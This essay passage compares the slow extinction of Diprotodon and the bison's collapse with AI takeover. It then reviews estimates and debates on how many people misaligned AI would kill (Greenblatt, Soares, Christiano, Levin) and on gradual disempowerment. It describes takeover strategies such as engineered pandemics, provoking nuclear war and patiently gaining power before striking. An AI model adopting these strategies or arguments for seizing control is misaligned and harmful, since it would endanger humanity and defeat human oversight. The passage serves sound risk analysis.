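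A newer set of models supports part of the argument. In *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna*, Bradshaw, Johnson and colleagues (2021) simulated 13 extinct species and eight living ones. They steadily worsened conditions for each species, such as by raising deaths among its young, and recorded how often its population fell below 50 females. Diprotodon was the most vulnerable of the extinct wombat-like animals in every scenario except reduced fertility.

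But five of the eight living species proved at least as vulnerable as most of the extinct ones, and the most vulnerable species did not die out first. Slow breeding can explain why light hunting would be dangerous, but not, on its own, why one species died out and another didn't.

### Humans or climate?

These models show that a little hunting could have wiped out Diprotodon, but researchers still disagree about whether people or a changing climate caused the Australian extinctions.

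The timing is the best evidence that people were responsible for the extinctions. In *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied a core of seabed mud, covering the past 150,000 years, from about 100 km off south-western Australia. They counted spores of a fungus that grows on the dung of plant-eating animals. The spores were plentiful until 45,000 years ago, then fell from 9.7% of the pollen count to 2% by 43,100 years ago. People had spread across Australia about 2,000 years before the fall began.

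The climate record doesn't match the fall nearly as well. Large animals had already lived through a period at least as cold and dry as the last ice age, and the region's forests had given way to shrubland some 25,000 years before the spores declined. Van der Kaars and colleagues therefore ruled out climate as the main cause and favoured Brook and Johnson's explanation. But their core covers only one region, and the spores can't show which species produced the dung.

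*Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* describes fossils of large animals that survived in north-eastern Australia until some time after about 40,000 years ago. (Sahul is the landmass that Australia and New Guinea formed when the sea was lower.) Extinctions in Sahul happened at different times in different regions and coincided with a drying climate, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid slaughter across the whole continent.

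*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that people and Australia's large animals lived alongside each other for about 13,500 years. Such a long overlap is easier to reconcile with slow hunting than with a sudden wave of killing, since hunters would have had enough time to eliminate many species gradually.

There is also very little physical evidence of hunting. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, re-examined a kangaroo bone that had long been some of the best evidence that people butchered extinct animals. Scans showed that somebody had cut it after it dried out, probably when it was already a fossil. They also reviewed the other claims, including one based on a Diprotodon bone from a rock shelter, and found no hard evidence that people killed any animal of an extinct large species. They add that this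 doesn't mean it never happened.

Archer and colleagues rightly object to treating the missing evidence as support for hunting. We would expect to find few or no kill sites whether people hunted lightly or not at all, so the lack of them neither supports nor refutes Brook and Johnson.

Recent reviews have not settled whether people or climate contributed more to the extinctions. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), a global review, found strong support for human pressure and little for climate. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more survived, and the losses came at very different times on different continents. However, *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* treats the relative importance of climate and people as an open debate, partly because direct dates for the extinctions are scarce. *Destructive by nature*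 cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions.

New evidence also keeps changing the estimated extinction dates. The University of Western Australia's *Megafauna survived until 6,500 years ago on New Guinea coast* (2026) describes a bone fragment which suggests that one kind of giant kangaroo survived in New Guinea for more than 30,000 years after its relatives disappeared from Australia. The researchers attribute its survival to rugged country and a sparse human population. They think habitat loss and a growing number of hunters may together have driven it extinct.

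People probably played a large part in the worldwide loss of large animals, since a changing climate doesn't easily explain why so many died out at such different times. The cause of Diprotodon's extinction is much less certain. If it was mostly climate, Diprotodon is a poor precedent for what a dominant species does to others, and Freitas-Groff's starting estimates, which attribute megafauna losses to humans, would be too high.

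Even the losses that researchers call rapid were slow by human standards. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid megafaunal extinction following human arrival throughout the New World*, re-analysed dates from the Americas, allowing for the fact that the latest fossil found is almost never from the last animal alive. In the 17 cases with enough dates, people and large animals overlapped for an average of 1,570 years, which is longer than the time since the fall of the western Roman Empire.

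### The American bison

The American bison survived those extinctions, which was unusual for a slow-breeding animal of the open plains. Among the 29 slow-breeding survivors, Johnson found only three without a habit or habitat that kept them away from people: the short-beaked echidna, the American bison and the European bison. Hunters have since brought both bison species close to extinction.

Many of the figures for the bison's collapse come from William Hornaday's *The Extermination of the American Bison* (1889). Hornaday, the Smithsonian Institution's chief taxidermist, wrote that counting the bison before 1870 would have been as hard as counting the leaves in a forest. By 1871, there were two main herds. The magazine *Natural History* gives his estimate of 3 million for the southern herd and notes that most other estimates were higher. The northern herd was probably half that size, which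 would make a total of at least 4.5 million.

People were killing bison faster than the animals could breed even before the first transcontinental railway, though the difficulty of getting bison products to market slowed the hunters a little. The railway made selling easier, brought in many more hunters, and split the bison into two herds. The slaughter of the southern herd began in 1871.

The destruction of the northern herd followed a few years later. According to Natural History's *The Coming Back of the Bison*, it began in earnest in 1876 and had spread across the herd's whole range by 1880. The Northern Pacific Railway sped it up. White and Native American hunters both took part, and they kept hunting as long as there were bison to kill. The hunting season that ended in February 1883 left a few thousand animals in scattered bands. Hornaday estimated that only 635 bison were running wild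 and unprotected in 1889.

Most of the hunters wanted robes and hides to sell. They meant to kill each animal but not to exterminate the species, and the loss of the bison eventually put them out of work. Some American officials welcomed that loss because the peoples of the Plains depended on bison and would find it harder to stay off reservations without them. The bison therefore faced more deliberate harm than Diprotodon, even if hunters did kill off Diprotodon.

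A fall from 4.5 million to 635 in 18 years is an average loss of about 39% a year. The table applies that rate and the invented 1% rate to a herd of 10,000.

| Years | Losing 1% a year | Losing 39% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 9,510 | 845 |
| 10 | 9,044 | 71 |
| 19 | 8,262 | none |
| 40 | 6,690 | none |
| 920 | none | none |

Anyone living on the Plains would have noticed bison declining by 39% a year. Congress debated laws to protect them in the early 1870s, before the worst of the killing in the north. By 1880, robe exports from the northern range had fallen by three quarters. Hunters continued anyway, and the last shipment of robes left Dakota Territory in 1884.

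Effective protection for bison came after the collapse. In a passage that the Library of Congress reproduces, Hornaday called for a protected herd and argued that it would cost very little and partly atone for the country's neglect. Canada moved a privately owned herd to a fenced park in Alberta, where the last animals arrived in 1909. Natural History reports that this herd had grown to 3,711 by 1918. That was more than three times the number of bison known to be alive in North America in 1889. The United States government also began to protect and build up its remaining herds.

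There are far more bison today, although good figures are harder to find. PBH Network's *Haunting Photos Of The Mass Extermination That Almost Wiped Out The American*, a popular account, puts the number at more than 500,000, a rough figure that almost certainly includes animals on private ranches. European bison have also recovered. Svenning and colleagues cite an increase of more than 16,000% since the early 1960s, from a very small number. These figures don't measure how well the animals live, and many live behind fences.

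### Did speed make the difference?

Diprotodon died out even though its decline was slow. A slow decline leaves more time to prevent extinction, but the time helps only if someone knows about the decline and is willing and able to stop it. The people who hunted Diprotodon in Australia may have had centuries in which hunting slightly less would have saved it, but they had no written counts and no conservation movement. Jens-Christian Svenning told Nautilus that these changes happened over such long periods and large areas that "no one had an overview".

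Visibility may have helped to save the bison, since the scale of the collapse gave Hornaday and others something to campaign about, but it helped very late. Congress had discussed the problem years before the northern herd was destroyed, and the hunting stopped mainly because almost no bison were left. There were still bison to protect only because a few hundred happened to escape and some people had kept others in captivity.

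American hunters killed passenger pigeons in enormous numbers during the same decades. The decline was just as visible, but this species went extinct when the last bird died in a zoo in 1914.

The history of the bison could support the opposite conclusion, that fast losses are more dangerous. Bison lived alongside human hunters for more than 10,000 years, then nearly went extinct in less than 20, once railways and a market for hides made it profitable to kill them by the million.

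Two cases that differ in so much besides speed can't establish a rule in either direction. The people who rescued the bison had newspapers, population estimates and governments that could fence off land. With the same things, Australian hunters 45,000 years ago might have noticed a loss of 1% a year and acted on it. Conservationists survey the forests where western lowland gorillas live, so they know about a decline that would be hard to see from the ground, but they haven't managed to stop it.

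More importantly, people can count themselves, work out what is happening and organise against it. Diprotodon and the bison could not, so any rescue had to come from humans. Japan's population has been falling by roughly half a percent a year, more slowly than the herd in the invented example, and the decline is a major political issue there. People would therefore very probably notice before long if a takeover were slowly reducing their numbers.

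A slow loss of control might be harder to spot, because governments track population much more carefully than they track who makes important decisions. Noticing it might not be enough to stop it, either. Many people knew that the bison were disappearing, but the people killing them were making money, and people might likewise tolerate a gradual loss of power if they profited from it.

In a sudden takeover, by contrast, people would probably notice as soon as AI systems used force, but by then they might have lost the means to resist. The survivors would depend for protection on the AI systems that had attacked them, as the last wild bison depended on humans.

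## How many people a sudden seizure of power would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that about half of all living people would die if misaligned AI systems seized power. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. They are still a good starting point for comparing modes of takeover, because he gives separate figures for different causes of death, and only some of those causes require a seizure of power.

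The 50% is an expected value, an average of the possible death tolls weighted by how likely each one is. It doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die. If a coin toss decided whether everyone or nobody died, the expected death toll would also be 50% of humanity.

### What the estimate covers

Greenblatt counts an outcome as a takeover if misaligned AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power. He excludes cases where the systems gained that power by paying people or trading with them and largely kept their side of the deals. He also excludes futures where digital descendants of people, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

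This definition is narrower than the broad sense of "takeover". The 2060 scenario in which companies and ministries gradually hire AI systems wouldn't count if the systems honoured their contracts. It might count if they used the contracts to get into a position to seize power and then broke them. The definition sets no time limit, so a seizure that took ten years would qualify.

Greenblatt's definition of death is unusually broad. It includes changing someone's mind so drastically, without informed consent, that they become a very different person. It also includes copying someone's brain into a computer (uploading) if they would object even after thinking it over. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He says he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, though full extinction could take much longer.

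### How people would die

AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power. For example, a system could release an engineered disease to stop governments from organising a response. Greenblatt thinks the seizure itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending partly on how capable the systems are. A system with a narrow advantage would find it harder to ensure victory without killing, and might go on killing afterwards if people could still threaten it. Failed attempts could also kill many people before any system succeeded.

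Greenblatt's estimate of these deaths is fairly low, partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, or at least want to avoid sanctions, and AI systems might not care about either. Greenblatt answered that mass killing also provokes resistance. A system that is quietly gaining power may do better to wait, and once it can kill most people at little risk to itself, it may have little to gain from doing so. This argument is persuasive if the system is patient and has a large lead, but less so if it expects people to discover it or a rival to act first.

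One critic suggested an AI could trick nuclear powers into attacking each other. Greenblatt thought a large exchange would probably kill under a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion people dying directly. The critic had expected more deaths but largely accepted the correction.

Very fast growth of AI-run industry could kill people as a side effect. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If AI-run industry on Earth started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight within 13 years. By a simple calculation, the planet would have to warm by more than 50°C to radiate that heat away. The doubling time is invented, but slower growth would only postpone the problem.

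Greenblatt also mentions AI systems stripping the biosphere for energy and materials, or taking apart the Earth. He thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone by default if the systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive.

Finally, AI systems might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Training data is full of material about humans, so a system could develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because a system that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the fate of people now alive. He estimates an 8% chance that such motives cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they cause extinction.

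### Why sparing people might cost so little

Preventing the deaths from industrial expansion would mainly require AI systems to delay it. They could let industry grow until it could build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

A delay matters because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, so a system that sets out later can reach slightly fewer of them. But the loss is slow. One month is about one part in 165 billion of the universe's present age. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably reduce the resources the systems could eventually use by well under a billionth.

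The systems would give up more by keeping the Earth itself habitable, since they would have to do more of their building in space. He guesses that this would delay them by less than three years, and probably less than one, which might still lose them only about a billionth of the total. A system that cared very slightly about sparing people might therefore put them in shelters and boil the oceans anyway.

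Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that AI systems would still need a reason to spare humanity, even if doing so took very few of their resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because someone asked.

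But Arnault, with his family and company, pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire. Rich people spend large sums on things they care about, so the comparison supports Yudkowsky only if AI systems wouldn't care about people at all. Greenblatt agrees that AI systems would need some motive to spare people, but he thinks they would probably have one, for either of two reasons.

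The more direct reason the systems might spare people is that they might care a little about them, or about respecting the wishes of any intelligent beings that already exist. The other is that somebody else might compensate them for keeping people alive. This could be an alien civilisation that they meet later, or one that they never meet, through what philosophers call acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might use some of its resources to further the goals of distant AI systems, but only those that it predicted would spare their makers.

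A critic in the same discussion pointed out that even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and a system that only slightly preferred a world with people in it might choose the galaxy instead. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring in which the system would give up a tiny share of its resources, however much it had. He added that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That is probably true of humans, but the argument depends on AI systems caring in this way too, which nobody has shown.

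Even with a slight motive, people could still die in large numbers. Greenblatt gives three reasons:

- The systems might be impatient, so that a month's delay seemed expensive to them. Impatient systems would also have less reason to take over in the first place.
- Several systems might be racing each other, so that any one that paused to protect people would lose a large share of the resources.
- The systems might never get around to it, or might make a mistake.

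Human behaviour makes the last of these plausible, because people are bad at acting on very minor priorities, even cheap ones. Protecting western lowland gorillas, for instance, would take a tiny share of the world's income, but it still hasn't happened.

A slight motive to spare people would do even less to prevent killing during the seizure itself, when sparing them risks defeat. If sparing people made a system one percentage point less likely to win, the system would be giving up about 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times more than a billionth. Only a system that cared a great deal about people would accept that.

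### How the numbers add up

Greenblatt starts with the chance that people get through the industrial expansion without mass deaths.

| Step | His guess | Chance of avoiding mass deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The systems have at least a slight motive to spare people | 85% likely | 85% if that were always enough |
| A slight motive turns out not to be enough | 20% likely | 68%, which he rounds to 70% |
| Some systems have much stronger motives, so failure is rarer | 15% instead of 20% | 72% |
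| The systems may not want to expand quickly | a small increase | about 75% |

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. To get the expected share of people killed, he starts with the 15%, then adds about 7 percentage points for cases in which a large fraction but not everyone dies and about 7 more for cases with fewer deaths. The total is 29%, or roughly 30%.

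If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the seizure of power itself to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction. He gives no calculation for this estimate, only the arguments about coups, resistance and capability.

He puts the chance of extinction at 15% from expansion, 4% from a wish to kill and about 4% from the seizure of power, and rounds the total up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that all the causes together kill about 35% of people. This adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people killed to about 50%.

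These figures change easily. In later comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own reasons at about 35%, compared with roughly 50% elsewhere in the discussion. He also gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough of an incentive, if the systems cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the 35% and 75% were independent, at least one motive would exist about 84% of the time, very close to his original 85%. But he agreed that the two are correlated, and the 75% is conditional, both of which should lower the 84%.

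### Soares and Christiano

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has argued that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone if it were truly indifferent to people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that such a system could take the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's. If it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to kill people in particular, since having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could compete with it.

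Someone in the discussion replied that guarding people would also take very few resources, because an advanced AI society could easily assign several superintelligent police officers to every human. This weakens the argument about rivals, at least once the systems are secure, but a completely indifferent system would have no reason to use even those few resources to guard people.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance at around 50% rather than 99%. Like Greenblatt, he thought that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI system's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he noted that people spend far more than that on things such as respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because sparing people would take so little, even a tiny preference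 for or against human survival would outweigh the value of the resources gained by not sparing them.

Christiano expected deaths mainly for reasons other than complete indifference. AI systems fighting each other might need to grow quickly or grab resources from people to win. Weak systems might carry out threats or kill people because they had no safer way to control them. Other systems might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

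Soares replied that *But why would the AI kill us?* only addressed indifferent systems. He expects indifference for separate reasons, mainly that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. The website for his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the point in *Resources for Chapter 5*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

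The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to act on this by building its own improved version of humanity, which he counts as killing the original. So they disagree partly about what a misaligned system would care about. A system that values human-like things might replace people with something it likes better, while one that respects existing people's wishes would leave them alive.

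Christiano seems right that nobody understands AI motives well enough to be nearly certain that a system wouldn't care about people. Soares's concern about replacement is also reasonable. Keeping people alive would take few resources, but that doesn't answer his concern, because a system that wanted to improve people wouldn't be aiming to save resources. Neither argument leads to a precise probability, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that no scientific method can determine the odds.

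### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Another critic of Greenblatt, Levin, thinks that intermediate outcomes are unlikely. Levin's estimate has two peaks:

- 29% for extinction or the survival of a tiny, powerless remnant
- 8% for the death of between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for the death of fewer than 1%

Levin argues that people would fight back if industry were making the planet unlivable, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that only some passengers survive.

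The comparison with airliners is weak. Passengers on one plane go through the same crash, whereas eight billion people live in very different places and would face different dangers. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population in a few years, and Grauer's gorillas have lost more than half their number without dying out. But neither case involved an attempt to kill the whole population, and a superintelligence that treated survivors as a threat might try to do that. Levin's point about resistance is therefore stronger than the airliner comparison.

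Levin's percentages also differ from Greenblatt's in that they include futures in which superintelligence arrives but never takes over. Levin says that expected deaths would be about 89% given a takeover. This figure follows if the 29% and the 8% are the takeovers, everyone dies in the 29% group, and on average half of people die in the 8% middle group. That gives 33 percentage points of expected deaths (29 + 4), divided by 37 percentage points of takeovers, or 89%.

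If that reconstruction is right, nearly all of the cases with few deaths involve no takeover, so most of the second peak disappears when only takeovers are counted. Greenblatt assigns much more probability to takeovers that kill few people. Asking both of them for "the chance of doom from AI" would hide this disagreement.

| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 50% expected deaths, 25% chance of extinction | AI systems seize power other than through deals they largely keep |
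| Soares | everyone dies | a superintelligence that doesn't care about people at all |
| Christiano | about 50% chance of billions of deaths | an AI takeover |
| Levin | 89% expected deaths | an AI takeover |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or nearly so | superintelligence, with or without a takeover |

Without assuming a takeover, Christiano put the chance of one at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. Dividing the second by the first gives 50% again, so his 11% and 50% estimates reflect the same view, though 11% sounds far more hopeful.

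### Deaths that don't require a seizure

AI systems would have reason to kill people for the sake of power only while people could still keep power from them or take it back. If people handed over control willingly, the systems would have nobody to defeat. Industrial expansion could still kill people, for example through the heat that factories give off, because the systems would need only to hold power and want to grow. A wish to harm people would come from how developers trained a system, so it doesn't depend on a seizure either.

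*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which nearly everyone dies without any seizure of power. Robots gain legal rights, take over most work, and eventually outnumber people as customers and voters. Landowners then replace crops with solar panels because the panels earn more. Most people starve within a few years of the end of farming, although nobody intended to kill them.

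In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows in which a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasantly until the systems have built an economy that doesn't need people. The systems then begin harvesting living things, including humans, for fuel and materials. Without the war, many people would have lived longer, but the harvest could still have killed them. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for these stories, which are illustrations rather than forecasts.

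Greenblatt doesn't calculate how much the seizure adds, but his figures allow a rough estimate. This estimate treats the three causes of death as independent and multiplies together the shares of people who would survive each one. For the wish to kill, it assumes that everyone dies in the 4% of cases that end in extinction and that about 70% of people die in another 4% of cases, which gives expected deaths of roughly 7%.

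| Causes included | Calculation of survivors | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, seizure and a wish to kill | 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 = 0.49 | 51% |
| Expansion and a wish to kill | 0.70 × 0.93 = 0.65 | 35% |
| Expansion only | 0.70 | 30% |

The top row is close to Greenblatt's own total, so the method summarizes his guesses reasonably well. Excluding killing for power reduces expected deaths from about half of humanity (about 4.2 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive) to roughly 30% to 35% (2.5 to 2.9 billion). The chance of extinction falls less, from about 25% to about 18%, because most of it comes from industrial expansion.

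We can't use this thought experiment to estimate how many people a gradual takeover would kill. Greenblatt's 30% was a guess about systems that had seized power, and systems that gained it by keeping their agreements might have different motives. They might be more willing to respect what people want, or years of competition might have favoured systems that devoted no resources to people. His figure could therefore be too high or too low for them. If his later, gloomier view of industrial expansion is right, it would be too low even for systems that seized power.

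The causes are probably not independent either. A system willing to kill billions of people to gain power is also less likely to pause its industry to spare the survivors. Some people who survived the seizure would then die in the expansion, and avoiding the seizure would save fewer lives than the table's figures imply.

Slowing a takeover down would not necessarily remove the seizure or make it less deadly. A system far more capable than people might take over in a day without killing anyone, since nobody could threaten it. If AI capabilities grew slowly, the first system to attempt a seizure might have only a small advantage, and might kill far more people to make up for it. The danger during a seizure therefore depends at least as much on how evenly matched the two sides are as on how quickly it happens.

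A takeover that began peacefully could still lead to killing. If Levin is right about resistance, people who had willingly given up power would fight once industry began to make the Earth unlivable. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of lawful displacement, some hungry people turn to violence, and the machines kill them.

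## Gradual disempowerment without any seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control of their future without a fight. Companies, governments and individuals would hand tasks to AI because it did them better or more cheaply, until people no longer had any influence over the outcome. In their account, this wouldn't require a sudden leap in AI capabilities, a coordinated bid for power, or even individual AI systems disobeying their users.

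### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give most people at least some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to machines, and they don't claim that the results are fair. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

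People are on both sides of most economic transactions. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas did paid work, and because the customer has money, which usually also comes from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse to follow orders.

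Culture has depended on people more loosely. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. This limited how much harm an idea could do and for how long, though it never prevented wars or genocides.

Earlier machines left all of this in place because they took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do both, as well as any new work people moved on to.

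### A country that stops living off wages

Suppose an insurance company employs 5,000 people to assess claims. A rival gives the same work to AI systems, settles claims in minutes and cuts its prices by a fifth. Customers switch, and the first company has to copy its rival or lose its business, however much its managers value their staff.

Other pressures also push companies to replace people with AI. A company can copy software in minutes, but training a person takes years. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions when they hire people, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Students who see the jobs disappearing stop training as claims assessors, so after a decade even a company that wanted to hire people would struggle to find any. Companies then replace managers too, because a board that insists on reviewing every investment and supplier is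 slower than one that leaves those decisions to AI.

Meanwhile, the former assessors read news written by AI and talk to AI companions that are more patient than their friends. Kulveit and colleagues write that an outcome like this is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But how well a story or political argument spreads now depends partly on how easily AI systems pick it up and pass it on. An early example was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but AI systems could also keep spreading a more damaging idea, even if it ruined the people who believed it.

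The government of this country does well at first. The table gives its yearly tax revenue in billions, with invented figures.

| Year | Taxes on people's wages and spending | Taxes on company profits | Total | Share from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 5 | 65 | 60 | 125 | 52% |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| 15 | 35 | 140 | 175 | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |

The government's income doubles in 20 years, so it can afford better hospitals and roads. But a general strike, which would have threatened most of that income in year 0, would threaten at most a tenth of it in year 20. If ministers then have to choose between electricity for homes and electricity for data centres, they have a financial reason to favour the data centres, which pay for nearly everything the government does. Elections still take place, but between elections the government loses little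 by ignoring what voters want.

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments can do without their citizens' taxes and use the oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. AI could make governments even less dependent on their citizens than oil does, because it could also replace soldiers, police officers and clerks. Automated surveillance might detect a protest before it began, and automated police would break up protests that human officers might refuse to.

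The comparison has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil, and its government still relies on its people's work. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet many rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group. They can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Legal rights can evidently protect people who are no longer useful to the state, but pensioners live among younger people whom the state does need. Nobody knows how well those rights would protect people if the state needed no one.

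### Why the state can't simply fix the economy

To remedy this, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money, which in the example could give every citizen a comfortable monthly payment. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would lose the leverage they had when their taxes funded the government, and the government could threaten to cut off their income. People would have more money but would depend completely on the state's continued goodwill.

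Other remedies have a similar drawback. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. If voters get more direct control over the state, so does whoever or whatever shapes their opinions. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and AI would give them larger profits and better ways to persuade.

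A country could ban companies from replacing people with AI. But the more money the ban cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it, and countries without a ban would grow faster. The strongest economies might then be those where people had the least say. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore predicts that limits on AI will work mostly as stopgaps, and it says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

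### From lost influence to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to leave humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish two versions. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic and political power shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they don't understand or influence.

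Either version could be an existential catastrophe. People might die out if they couldn't feed themselves. Even if they lived well, permanently losing the ability to direct the world's resources would deprive them of most of what their future could have been.

The paper gives no probability for this, but it quotes one from Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the story of starvation after the end of farming. In 2024, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of the risk from other dangers. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. So "gradual" here may mean a decade or two, which is no slower than the destruction of the bison herds.

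The step from lost influence to catastrophe is the weakest in the argument. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell to 1%, they would have as much in total as they do now. They could buy less land, since its supply can't grow a hundredfold, but mass starvation would require them to lose nearly all their property, pensions and public support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, whose wealth didn't stop industrialists from overtaking them. But the aristocrats lost influence without starving, so they are an example only of relative disempowerment.

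Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent and on what the AI systems do with everything humans don't control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine vast computations that serve no human purpose. That would be a terrible waste, but their account of competition doesn't establish that it would happen. Carlsmith leaves room for disempowerment without catastrophe by treating the two as separate premises.

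One objection is that if every AI system obeyed its owner, power should stay with the owners, and a voter's AI adviser could warn her that her influence was shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would make too many decisions too quickly for owners to follow, and that owners who slowed them down would lose to those who didn't. They do list AI delegates that argue for people's interests as a possible remedy.

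An AI that obeys one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated simple grid worlds in which an AI assistant helped one user while a bystander shared the space. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of the settings when it inferred the user's goal and could intervene directly, and in 27% when it instead tried to increase the user's own power to act. No assistant aimed to harm the bystander. A grid world is very different from a country, but the experiment shows that obedient systems can take power from people they were not told to consider.

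### Collapse instead of replacement

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk from accumulative risk, which builds slowly and ends in collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the lesser harms that build up in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, called MISTER. AI assistants manipulate people, and attackers use AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Surveillance spreads, trust declines, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose legal rights. These harms slowly converge until something triggers a chain of failures from which society can't recover.

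For example, suppose hackers shut down a power grid for a week. In a healthy country, people follow official advice, banks extend credit and the army delivers food. But if people have learned from years of faked videos to disbelieve every announcement, and banks and public services are already close to failing, the same blackout could cause bank runs and looting.

In this scenario institutions break down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they keep running, perhaps better than ever, but no longer serve people. The warning signs would therefore be almost opposite. Bank failures, blackouts and falling trust would likely precede a collapse, but economic growth could be strong and public services excellent before people were replaced.

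The two would also harm people differently. A collapse could kill enormous numbers of people within months as supplies of food and medicine failed, while replacement might kill nobody for decades. A collapse might also leave AI systems with no power at all, since data centres need electricity and spare parts too. In that case, AI would have caused a catastrophe but not a takeover, even in the broad sense.

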